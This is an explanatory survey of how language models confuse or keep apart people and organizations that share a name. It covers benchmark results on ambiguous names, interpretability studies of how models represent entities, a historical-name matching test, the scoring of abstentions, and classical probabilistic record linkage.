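In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave three newer models 1,000 AmbigDocs questions about shared names. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.2% right, GPT-4o-mini 51.5% and Qwen2.5 72B 41.2%. An answer counted as right if it included every correct answer and no wrong one. "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio" would apparently pass, so these scores mostly reflect omissions.

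Their other results are more relevant to namesakes. Each of 200 questions was about two entities, one with a single document and the other with one to three. As the imbalance grew, scores fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to leave out the less documented entity. A private person who shares a name with a celebrity is in roughly the same position as that entity. Giving each document to a separate copy of the model and then combining the answers reduced the effect of the imbalance and raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the AmbigDocs questions from 51.5% to 63%.

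Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPAMBIGQA*, tested models that could search Wikipedia. Their questions take several steps, such as finding every actor in "Heat" who has won an Academy Award, when several films have that title. GPT-5 found 71% of the correct answers to questions without an ambiguous name and 48% to questions with one. Of the answers it gave to the ambiguous questions, 91% were correct. The two sets contain different questions, so ambiguous names may not account for the whole difference. Prompting GPT-5 to expand and disambiguate the question before searching raised the share of correct answers it found on ambiguous questions by 13 points. So GPT-5 mainly overlooked some of the namesakes. The scores do not measure how often it merged the namesakes it did find.

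Organizations are even less well covered. AmbigDocs includes some, and its question-generation prompt gives the example of "Young Conservatives", the name of both a Czech youth organization for people aged 15 to 35 and a British one for people aged 25 and under. But neither AmbigDocs nor DEEPAMBIGQA reports a separate result for organizations with the same name.

The closest recent measurement of merging comes from *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026), which studied agents that compare several products or customer accounts, choose one and then describe it. The agents sometimes described the chosen item with another item's details. In simulated customer service for a phone company, 54% of the runs with Qwen3-32B contained such a mix-up, as did 17% of the runs in which the agent completed its task correctly. With Gemma 4 31B, fewer than 1% of runs contained an error of this general kind.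 The items did not have to share a name, so considering several entities at once may be enough to cause confusion.

In the same experiments, Zhu, Guo and Dong tested how well various methods could separate wrongly attributed claims from correct ones in shopping tasks, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. FActScore scored just 58, while a language model that checked claims only against the chosen item's data scored 72. However, most of the errors in these tasks came from the agent describing an item as having whatever feature the user had asked for, rather than confusing two items.

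Current scoring of biographies may have the same weakness. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), rechecking claims against the subject's own Wikipedia article lowers precision by about twenty points for methods that produce long texts. Shared names could explain part of that drop, but so could true facts that the article leaves out.

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a case in which a database built from a language model's own knowledge merged two people with the same name. The system identified the Eleonora Gonzaga who influenced Guidobaldo II della Rovere, Duke of Urbino, as the one who married the Holy Roman Emperor in 1622. The duke's Eleonora was his mother, who died in 1550. The related database *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) records which candidates the system considered each time it decided whether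 two names referred to the same entity, so users can at least look up how such an error happened.

Nobody appears to have run AmbigBio, or a close equivalent, on the leading models of late 2026, so there is no measurement of how often they merge people or organizations with the same name. ChatGPT's lead over the open models in 2024 suggests that better models keep labelled passages apart more reliably, and their rate of merging on AmbigBio may now be very low. A low rate there would not show how well they keep entities apart on pages without labels.

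### What the scores leave out

Like liability of the Munich kind, D-FActScore penalizes false matches but hardly penalizes missed ones. Suppose a model describes the tax lecturer and then "another Daniel Reeve" who joined the university in 2019, when they are the same man. The scorer matches both groups of facts to the same article, which supports them all, so the score is 100%. Chiang and Lee tried assigning each group a different article, but dropped this step from the automatic scorer because it made little difference. That is to be expected on Wikipedia, where each person normally has one article, but on the open web information about one person is scattered over many pages.

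Wikipedia's editors have also already done the hardest part, which is deciding which facts belong to which Dick Hanley, and the passage titles give the model the result. Chiang and Lee contrast this with a doctoral student who has no Wikipedia article, only a LinkedIn profile and some publication pages under the same name. Anyone writing or checking the student's biography must first work out which of those pages are the student's. A careful model would often be unsure, and AmbigBio contains no cases where being unsure is the right response.

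*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) tests whether systems notice that a question is ambiguous, using questions built from names such as Billy Preston, which belongs to both a musician and a basketball player. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that gathers an expert's public work, runs one web search to check whether a name is ambiguous before it collects anything. If it is, the user picks a person, or the program stops and asks for a clearer description. This establishes which person the user means, but not whether each page found later is about that person.

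None of the merging scores account for confidence. Suppose two models each write 100 facts, of which 80 are true of the right person and 20 belong to a namesake. Both have a D-FActScore of 80%. The models are then asked how sure they are that each fact concerns the right person. The first answers 95% every time, while the second answers 95% for the 80 correct facts and 30% for the others. Their Brier scores are 0.18 and 0.02, and only the second model could have warned its reader about the doubtful facts or left them out. A test can distinguish the two models only if it has them give a probability or lets them decline to answer, as researchers have done with pairs of historical names.

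## How a model represents two entities with one name

A model can warn readers about a doubtful fact only if it represents the people who share a name differently. By examining the numbers models compute as they process text, researchers have found that models usually represent entities with the same name differently when the surrounding words distinguish them. They have also found an internal signal that a name is familiar. This signal makes a model more likely to answer, but it probably reveals little about which entity with that name the user means.

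### From one vector to several

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. At this stage, "Georgia" has the same vector in a sentence about Tbilisi as in one about Atlanta. The vectors then pass through a series of layers (32 in Llama-2 7B). In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. After a few layers, the vector at "Georgia" reflects whether the words before it were about the country or the US state.

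When a name has several tokens, attention in the early layers combines information about the whole name at the last token. Later layers retrieve facts from that position and move them to where the model writes its answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, confirmed this sequence in Google's Gemma 2 models.

Words affect only the tokens that come after them. In "Daniel Reeve lectures on tax law in Bristol", the model computes the vectors for the name without using the rest of the sentence, though a second mention of Reeve can draw on all of it. Without context, two namesakes produce identical input and therefore identical vectors, so better processing of the spelling could not have helped the models that *When Names Cross Scripts* tested on historical people with the same name.

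### How well context separates them

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* measured this separation on about 30,000 sentences containing 602 ambiguous names shared by 1,386 entities. The researchers fed each sentence to a model twice in a row and read the vector at the name's second appearance, so that the whole sentence could influence it. They averaged the vectors for each entity, then assigned every mention to the entity with the nearest average.

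Suppose ten sentences mention Georgia, six meaning the country and four the state, and one of the six lies nearer to the state's average. One group then holds five mentions of the country, and the other holds four of the state and one stray. Purity is the share of mentions that belong to the majority entity of their group, here (5 + 4)/10 = 0.9. Inverse purity is the share that land in their own entity's group, which is also 0.9 here. They work much like precision and recall, and the study combines them as

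F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity).

The final score summarizes F1 over names that are ambiguous to different degrees. "Ohio" is barely ambiguous, because 198 of its 210 mentions meant the state and only 12 the river. "Oxford" is more so, with 26 mentions of the city, 13 of the university and 6 each of a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency. The researchers ran a similar test on entities that have several names. Llama-2 7B scored as follows:

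| Layer | One name, several entities | One entity, several names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The columns use differently grouped data, so only changes within a column are meaningful. At layer 0 the model does no better at separating namesakes than a system that gives every name one fixed vector, which scores 0.375. Most of the improvement comes in the first layer. In a plot of the vectors for "Georgia", the country and the state are mixed at layer 0 and form clearly separate groups by layer 8. The best layers of the five models tested scored between 0.80 and 0.89.

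The second column falls again after layer 8, perhaps because the later layers prepare the next word rather than represent the current one. Names that look very different are the hardest to link to one entity. For entities like the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which also went by "Taugrés", Llama-2 7B scored about 0.5.

A score of 0.87 means, very roughly, that one mention in eight lies closer to another entity than to its own. The error rate is probably higher for private people, because the study dropped entities with fewer than five sentences, and a city is presumably easier to tell from a university than one accountant is from another.

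The scores also show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Before measuring, the researchers compressed each vector to 20 numbers, using the correct answers to find the directions that best separate the entities. They also inserted the vector for a mention into a new prompt and asked Llama-2 13B which of two similar entities it referred to, such as San Diego or San Francisco. The model was right about 74% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy was only slightly higher for entities that were better separated (a correlation of 0.18). The unnatural procedure may have caused some of the errors, but the result suggests that a model can have two entities well separated and still pick the wrong one.

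### Famous names and lookalikes

When a name appears with little context, models tend to treat it as referring to a well-known entity. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave models first names and recorded which word they predicted next. GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, followed "Donald" with "Trump" 71% of the time when it had no other text, and 99% of the time after a phrase about a CNN report. It still did so 34% of the time when the speaker was introducing a best friend, who is very unlikely to be the president.

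Context could also change which celebrity the model chose. It completed "Marco" with "Rubio" in the news sentence and with "Polo" in a sentence about a new biography. A model trained on fiction rarely completed first names with the surnames of people in the news. The models' prior, the probability they gave each person with a given name before seeing any identifying detail, thus depended on how much their training text discussed that person. For a private individual, the number of people who share the name is usually more relevant.

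Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones still confuse people who have much in common. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases when the options were names alone. In many of these errors, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately but failed to apply them in the comparison.

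Hu and colleagues explain this by how often each association appears in the training text. In their account, the more the misleading association outnumbers the correct one, the higher the odds of a wrong answer. Their proof assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion, so their experiment is better evidence than their theory. The experiment involved people with different names, so it probably understates the difficulty with namesakes.

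Spelling can mislead a model about what kind of thing a name refers to. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected over 12,000 real human names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put these names in short texts that would suit either a person or a thing. Models took the surname Adomite for a substance, probably because it resembles the mineral adamite. GPT-5 detected 97% of common first names as personal information, 72% of the unusual names and only 12% of those that resembled minerals.

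In a small survey, people recognized only about two thirds of a selection of names that models often missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 78% of the unusual names, which rose to 95% when the prompt included an example of a woman called Italys. This suggests that the model could read the sentences but often didn't treat the word as a possible name.

### A familiar name is not an identified person

Ferrando and colleagues studied how a model decides whether it can answer. They asked Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's vectors into components that often have a recognizable meaning. Some components were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on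 unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a "known" component, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an "unknown" one.

These components influence what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. They could also make it refuse a question about a famous player this way. Strengthening the "known" component had a weaker effect overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The "unknown" component also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that look up facts.

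Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses by default because a group of "can't answer" components is active for any question, unless the components for a familiar entity suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responded that it had no record of him, but it answered basketball for Michael Jordan. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" components during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

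This account is incomplete. The researchers had to push the components far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" components was not enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan.

The mechanism can allow the model to answer when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several of the "known" components were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline that question too.

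Neither study tested names that several people share, so applying their results to namesakes is an inference. Suppose a famous footballer were also called Daniel Reeve and that, before considering the signal, there was an 80% chance the user meant the footballer and a 20% chance they meant the tax lecturer. The name would presumably be familiar to the model in both cases, so the signal should leave the odds at 80 to 20. But it would still make the model more likely to answer, so a question about the lecturer might be answered with facts about the footballer, which would be worse than the refusal that a question about Michael Batkin gets.

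*Contrastive Projection* (2026) found that in the small model Phi-2, the name Tesla brought up alternating current and Curie brought up radioactivity, while an invented name brought up only fragments of itself. This suggests that when an obscure person shares a famous person's name, the model would probably retrieve the famous person's facts.

The familiarity signal might weaken if the preceding text described the more obscure of two entities with the same name, since context affects the vector at the name. Researchers could test this by placing the name after a description of each entity and comparing the signal's strength. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) sorts its test entities into famous, real but obscure, and invented ones. An obscure person with a famous name falls between the first two groups.

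*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models know a particular person. It gives 36 models a name with a short description and credits only a correct, specific fact that they could not have guessed from the description. A fluent biography of the wrong person and a refusal both score 0, so the score does not measure how often a familiar name led a model to describe the wrong person.

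### Sorting a model's own statements into entities

The vectors show whether entities can be separated inside a model. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* instead examines the facts a model outputs about them. Its database, GPTKB 2.0, contains about 1.6 million entities and 38 million facts, all from GPT-5.1. Treating each distinct name as one entity would have merged 131,990 of these entities into 41,275.

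The system starts with one person, the engineer Vannevar Bush, asks the model for facts, and then asks about each entity those facts mention. It has to decide every time whether a mention is new. In the fact that the actor Mathieu Amalric's notable works include "Munich", for example, the name refers to a film, though the database may already contain the city. The decision has up to three steps:

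1. The system finds the five entities with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini sees their descriptions and the new fact, and picks a match, "none of the above" or "unsure".
2. If the answer is "none of the above", GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description of the new entity.
3. GPT-5-mini compares that description with those of existing entities that have exactly the same name. This catches matches that the first search missed, which happens with names like "Faculty of Law" that hundreds of entities share.

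The researchers checked 100 cases of each kind of decision by hand:

| Decision | Wrong | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Merge a mention with an entity of the same name | 2 | Two women named Eleonora Gonzaga |
| Merge a mention with an entity of a different name | 9 | GSettings, a programming interface, and dconf, the storage system behind it |
| Keep two entities with the same name apart | 0 | None found |
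| Keep an entity apart from others with similar names | 5 | Two entries for one square in Mexico City |

The first two rows count false matches and the last two count missed matches. For the last row, the researchers checked only the 20 most similar names, so they would have missed duplicates with very different names. The samples are small, but a 2% error rate would mean over 100,000 wrong merges among the roughly 5.8 million the system had made by the time it had explored 500,000 entities.

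The third step seems worthwhile. In a smaller database built without it, 5 of 100 entities that should have been new were wrongly merged into existing ones. In 22 of 100 correct merges, the database also contained a duplicate of the entity that should have been merged earlier.

In the Gonzaga case, GPT-5.1's original statement was plausible and became wrong only when GPT-5-mini attached it to the later Eleonora. The statement mentioned the Duke of Urbino, while the later Eleonora's description listed her husband as the emperor Ferdinand II, so a more careful comparison could have found the conflict.

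### Mixed in the weights or mixed in the answer

A model can merge two people's biographies in two ways. Facts about both people may have blended in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training text has no identifiers for the entities it mentions, so a sentence that says only that Daniel Reeve committed fraud strengthens the association between the name and fraud, whichever Reeve it concerns. The model may also combine documents about different people while it writes an answer, even if its weights contain nothing about those people.

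A developer can often tell these apart by asking the same question without documents, with each document separately, and with all of them together. An error that appears without documents comes from the weights. If the model reads each document correctly by itself but merges the people when given both, the error comes from how it combines the documents. The mergers that Lee and colleagues found in AmbigDocs, and those in AmbigBio, probably arose while the models were combining documents, because both tests gave the models passages to work from.

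The court cases are harder to classify from outside. Bing and Google write their summaries from search results, so joined documents are the more likely cause. But none of the pages linked in the Munich overviews connected the publishers with the other companies, which is compatible with either cause. Both causes can also contribute to the same error. If a retrieved page has little information about an obscure person, a model might fill the gaps with what its weights associate with a famous namesake.

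How well a model could estimate its uncertainty depends on whether it is reading documents or recalling facts from its weights. With two documents, it can compare dates, places and occupations, as a record linkage system would, and give a probability that they concern one person. When it recalls a fact from its weights, it doesn't have the source text, so it may have no second record to compare. It can help to repeat the question with a description attached, such as "Daniel Reeve, the tax lecturer", as GPTKB 2.0 does for every entity. This works only if training kept the two people separate.

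## Asking models whether two historical names are one person

A model given only two names has to rely on what it recalls about them. If it is also given a description of each person, it can compare the descriptions. *When Names Cross Scripts* measured how much difference the descriptions make on its own benchmark, MHER (Mongol-world Historical Entity Reconciliation), published in August 2026.

One of its examples is the name Oghul Qaimish. A woman of that name, the widow of Güyük Khan, ruled the Mongol Empire as regent from 1248 to 1251. Another Oghul Qaimish married Möngke Khan, who had the regent executed. A historian who finds the name in two chronicles cannot tell from the spelling whether they concern the same woman. The Reeve case poses the same kind of problem.

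### The test

MHER covers 84 people whose names survive in several scripts and many spellings. The researchers paired mentions of these people so that half of the pairs refer to the same person and half to two different people. They used 316 pairs for the main test. For 108 of these, they also ran a version that added a short description of each person, with details such as dates, relatives, offices and places.

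Each description had to come from a source tied to that particular mention, and the two descriptions in a true match had to come from independent sources. No description could state that two names belonged to one person or list the person's other names. An early version used the same description for several mentions of a person, which gave away the true matches, so the researchers scrapped it and started again.

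For each pair, a model gave probabilities for "same", "different" and "ambiguous" that added up to 1. The highest one counted as its answer, and an exact tie counted as "ambiguous". A model could abstain by choosing "ambiguous", but this was never the correct answer in the main test, because the researchers had included only pairs they considered settled.

The models tested were Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the small open model Qwen3-8B, and three versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as fast and affordable.

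### Names alone

The published percentages correspond to these counts for the 316 pairs:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 111 | 4 | 201 (63.6%) | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53 | 0 | 263 (83.2%) | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 0 | 297 (94.0%) | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 0 | 303 (95.9%) | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 212 | 104 | 0 | 67.1% |

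Ordinary accuracy counts an abstention as a failure. By this measure, Qwen3-8B comes first with 67.1% and OpenAI's flagship comes last with 4.1%, but the ranking mostly reflects how willing each model was to guess. Qwen barely beat a Google embedding model (64.9%) that only measured how similar the two names were.

Sol got every answer right, but it gave only 13. A model that is wrong one time in five would still get 13 in a row right about 5% of the time. Gemini's 53 correct answers are better evidence of reliability.

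Terra answered 115 pairs and got 111 right, so the names alone were apparently enough for many of them. Sol must have abstained on at least 102 of those 115. Fame may explain some of the answers, because Luna was more likely to recognize a true match when the person was prominent (a correlation of 0.35), though Terra and Sol showed almost no such pattern.

A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model abstains because it is uncertain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the confidence required for an answer from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. MHER also listed abstention as an answer option, which may explain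 some of the abstentions. It can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen had the same option and never used it.

### Adding descriptions

The next table shows what percentage of the 108 pairs each model got right. In the last column, the descriptions belonged to other people.

| Model | Names only | Descriptions only | Names and descriptions | Names with swapped descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
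| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.4 | 87.0 | 100 | 14–17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4 | 94.4 | 100 | 49–50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.5 | 80.6 | 99.1 | 11–22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.6 | 92.6 | 99.1 | 1–5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 94.4 | 88.0 | 57–64 |

Given names and correct descriptions, the four commercial models made no wrong judgments, though Luna and Sol each abstained once. Given only names, the four had abstained on 65% to 95% of these pairs, so their caution depended at least partly on the evidence, though the prompt may also have contributed. Qwen corrected 23 of its errors but made 9 new ones, and its overall gain is only weakly significant.

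The descriptions contained most of the useful information. A program that only counted the words two descriptions shared got 76.9% right, and the embedding model got 86.1%, so some pairs require little historical reasoning.

### Five pairs with identical names

In five of the 108 pairs, two different people have exactly the same name. When the five models saw only the names, they got none of the 25 judgments right. With descriptions, they got 24 right, and Sol abstained on the other.

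Of the 25 failures behind the 0 out of 25, between 17 and 20 were abstentions and between 5 and 8 were false matches, where the model merged two people. Luna, Sol and Gemini gave no wrong answers in the names-only test, so all 15 of their failures must have been abstentions. Qwen never abstained, so its five were false matches. Terra gave three wrong answers on the 108 pairs, so at most three of its five failures were false matches. Abstaining is a sensible response to two identical names with no other information.

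Even Qwen's five errors are less serious than they look. The researchers also scored a simple program that answered "same" only when the spellings were identical, and its scores imply that none of the 316 pairs is a true match with identical spellings. In a real archive, an unusual name that appears in two chronicles of the same court will often belong to one person, so "probably the same" could be well calibrated. MHER can't test this, because its identical names always refer to different people.

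### When a name outweighs the evidence

Qwen was less accurate with names and descriptions (88.0%) than with descriptions alone (94.4%). With both, it found all 54 true matches (100% recall) but also reported 13 false ones (81% precision).

Ten of those 13 pairs were ones that Qwen had correctly judged "different" when the names were hidden. The researchers sorted these ten errors by the explanations the model gave:

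- In five, it asserted without support that one name was an alias or transliteration of the other.
- In four, its explanation acknowledged conflicts, such as different dates or families, but it still answered "same".
- In one, it confused two people whose roles or dates were only roughly similar.

Names also corrected three of Qwen's errors, and a ten-to-three split could be chance (p = 0.09). The direction of the errors is more informative, since all 13 treated two people as one. A search engine's model could also confuse two namesakes, even if the pages it retrieves contain enough to tell them apart. Developers could check for this by hiding the names, asking again, and reviewing any pair that the model calls "same" only when it sees the names.

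### Descriptions of the wrong people

In the swapped version, the researchers attached descriptions of other people and told the models that they had done so. The models should therefore have ignored the descriptions and relied on the names. The three OpenAI models abstained on 78% to 96% of the pairs. Gemini had abstained on 80% of the same pairs when given only the names, but adding the descriptions cut that to 3% to 6%. It was right about half the time, as it would have been by always answering "different", which is the answer that two unrelated descriptions suggest.

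Because the prompt mentioned the swap, this experiment does not show whether a model would notice on its own that a description belongs to someone else. A model used in a search engine needs that ability, since it gets no warning when a page is about a namesake.

The researchers also set aside ten pairs whose identity scholars have not settled. They gave the models only the names, and told them that the question was unresolved and that they did not have to choose between "same" and "different". All five models answered "ambiguous" for all ten pairs. Even Qwen can evidently abstain when the prompt suggests it, but this tests whether models follow instructions rather than whether they recognize uncertainty.

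### How to score a refusal

MHER's version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three answers, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. With names and descriptions, the commercial models scored between 0.001 and 0.012, while Qwen scored 0.202, worse than its 0.164 with descriptions alone. Adding the names raised the average probability Qwen gave the correct answer from 0.73 to 0.79, but its score worsened because it was fairly confident in some of its false matches. With swapped descriptions, Gemini scored about 0.85, worse than the 0.50 it would have scored by giving "same" and "different" equal probabilities every time.

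This score can treat a justified refusal as harshly as a confident mistake. Suppose a model sees the name Oghul Qaimish twice, with no descriptions, and the two women are in fact different:

| Same | Different | Ambiguous | Counts as | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | Abstention | 2.00 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | Abstention | 1.46 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | Abstention (a tie) | 0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | False match | 1.62 |
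| 100% | 0% | 0% | False match | 2.00 |

The first score is 0² + (0 − 1)² + 1² = 2, the same as for a model that puts 100% on a false match. The first and third rows count as the same action, but the first score is four times the third. Over many pairs, a model that chose by coin toss and put 100% on its choice would average 1.00, half the score of one that always put 100% on "ambiguous".

The score treats "ambiguous" as a possible outcome, but that outcome never occurs in the main test. The answer presumably indicates that the evidence is insufficient, which can be true even though the two women were different people. The best way to lower the score is always to give "ambiguous" a probability of zero, so training a model on this score would teach it not to use that answer.

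One solution is to ask the model first for the probability that both mentions refer to the same person, and then whether it will answer or abstain. The Brier score applies only to the probability, so a model could give 50% for the two Oghul Qaimishes and abstain without an extra penalty.

Another solution is to include cases in which abstaining is correct. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a fast decision model, was trained on some questions with an abstention option, and the right answer was removed from exactly those where the model should abstain. An identity test could similarly include pairs labelled as having too little information to decide. Someone would have to judge which pairs those are, though, and Terra's 111 correct answers show that two names are sometimes enough to decide.

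Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Evaluators would compute the Brier score only on the questions a model answered and report it next to the abstention rate.

Separate counts also let us choose how heavily to penalize errors. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none and a wrong answer loses one, Qwen scores 108 on the 316 names-only pairs and Terra 107, well ahead of Gemini's 53, Luna's 19 and Sol's 13. If a wrong answer loses fifty points, the ratio assumed earlier for a false accusation against Ashley MacIsaac, Gemini leads with 53, while Terra falls to −89 and Qwen to −4,988. Whether Terra answered too often or Sol abstained too often depends on the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required level of confidence in the prompt, so that a model can abstain when its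 confidence is lower.

### How far the results carry

A pair could enter the group of 108 only if the researchers found suitable evidence for both sides. Archives and web pages often offer less. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) suggests how models handle weaker evidence. Its researchers had two Claude models judge 372 borderline pairs of authors in transportation research from their names, usual journals, three paper titles and shared coauthors. The models gave the same verdict on only 42% of the pairs. One answered "same" and the other "different" in just 11 cases. In the other 204 disagreements, only one model was unsure, so the models differed mainly over how much evidence is enough.

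Both models were at least 80% confident that seven of the pairs were true matches, but one of the seven, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, was wrong. The two have different given names but had worked with the same people. The models should have given more weight to the names in this case, although Qwen gave names too much weight elsewhere.

MHER's even split between true matches and non-matches also inflates precision. Qwen merged 13 of the 54 pairs of different people, or 24%. At that rate, in a file where one pair in a hundred was a true match, only about 4% of its links would be correct. The actual figure would probably be higher, since the researchers chose non-matches that were easy to confuse. The commercial models merged none of the 54, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of around 5%.

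The 84 people recur in several pairs, but leaving out any one person changed the commercial models' gains by at most about two points. A curator checked the identities against scholarly sources, without independent labels from several historians. The researchers have not yet released the pairs, descriptions or prompts, so outsiders cannot examine individual items or repeat the test. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

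MHER also provides little evidence about how models handle moderate uncertainty. The commercial models mostly abstained when they saw only names, and with descriptions they gave the correct answer an average probability of 97% to 99%. Calibration matters most between these extremes, when the evidence justifies a probability of 60% or 80%. Researchers could create such cases by revealing the descriptions one detail at a time, then measure how much each detail changes the model's probability. They would need to know how much it should change, which depends on how often that detail matches when the two names belong to one person and how often it matches when they belong to different people.

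## A hospital record matcher that states its odds

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. For a matching birth date, it is how often birth dates match in records of the same person, divided by how often they match in records of different people. Specialists in record linkage have used these ratios since 1959. In 2023, researchers in Cambridge published a matcher for hospital records that turns them into explicit odds. They checked its links against patients' NHS numbers, so their results give some idea of how far to trust such odds.

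### Why a rare name counts for more

Howard Newcombe's team wanted to trace families through public records, partly to find out what people exposed to low levels of radiation eventually die of. Their first task was to match 34,138 births registered in British Columbia in 1955 to the parents' marriages in a file of 114,471. In about a tenth of the true matches, the birth and marriage records disagreed on at least one surname, birthplace or first initial.

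Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, explain their method with birthplaces. If a birth record and a marriage record both describe a husband and wife from British Columbia, the agreement is weak evidence that the records concern the same couple, because most couples in the file would fit. Agreement on a husband from Switzerland and a wife from New Zealand is much stronger evidence, because an unrelated couple would rarely match by chance. Two records of one couple should agree about equally often in either case, so the likelihood ratio is roughly one divided by the frequency of the birthplace or, when comparing names, of the name.

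To let a computer add up the evidence, they took logarithms to base 2 and called the results weights. A weight of +10 means that the agreement is about 1,000 times as likely in a true match as in a chance pairing. Newcombe (1967), in *Record Linking*, gives these examples:

| Comparison | Frequency in true matches | Frequency in other pairs | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both initials are J | 1/16 | 1/256 | 16 | +4 |
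| Both initials are Z | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 | +10 |
| Both are male | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | +1 |
| Cities differ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Initials differ | 1/40 | 32/40 | 1/32 | −5 |
| Sexes differ | 1/8,000 | 1/2 | 1/4,000 | −12 |

Different cities barely count against a match, because people move. Two male records with the initial Z and different cities get 1 + 10 − 1 = +10, while the same pair with the initial J gets only +4. Near misses need no special rule. For example, ages one year apart are more common in true matches than in chance pairings, so they get a positive weight.

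One extra field can greatly reduce matching errors even if it is often slightly wrong. In a sample of 2,174 true links, Newcombe and colleagues found that adding the couple's ages cut wrong links from 26 to 4 and missed links from 5 to 1.

### What the 1969 theory guarantees

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter worked at Canada's national statistics office. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, treat the result of comparing two records as a pattern, such as "surname agrees, birth date differs". Each pattern has two probabilities: m, the share of matching pairs that show it, and u, the share of non-matching pairs that show it. The pattern's likelihood ratio is m/u. If the fields are independent of one another, its logarithm is a sum with one term per field:

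log(m/u) = log(m₁/u₁) + log(m₂/u₂) + …

The user decides what share of non-matching pairs the matcher may wrongly link, and what share of matching pairs it may wrongly reject. The matcher ranks the patterns by m/u. It links pairs from the top of the ranking until it reaches the limit on false matches, and rejects pairs from the bottom until it reaches the limit on missed matches. These two stopping points are the thresholds, and a person reviews the pairs between them.

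In an invented example, surnames agree in 95% of matching pairs and 1% of non-matching pairs. Birth dates agree in 98% of matching pairs and 0.01% of non-matching pairs. The user lets the matcher link 0.01% of the non-matching pairs and reject 0.1% of the matching ones.

| Surname | Birth date | m | u | m/u | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 93.1% | 0.0001% | 931,000 | Link |
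| Differs | Agrees | 4.9% | 0.0099% | 495 | Link |
| Agrees | Differs | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.9 | Review |
| Differs | Differs | 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.001 | Do not link |

Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule using the same comparisons and error rates sends fewer pairs to review. Linking a pattern settles some true matches (m) but also links some false ones (u), so the patterns with the highest ratio of m to u make the best use of the permitted errors. Fellegi and Sunter wanted a small review pile because manual checking is expensive, and they doubted that a procedure that left many pairs undecided would be useful.

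The guarantee does not cover precision. The earlier file of 1,000 records has 499,000 non-matching pairs. On that file, the rule in the table would make about 50 false links and 490 true ones, so 9% of its links would be wrong. With ten times as many people, it would make about 5,000 false links and 4,900 true ones, so about half its links would be wrong even though neither error rate had changed.

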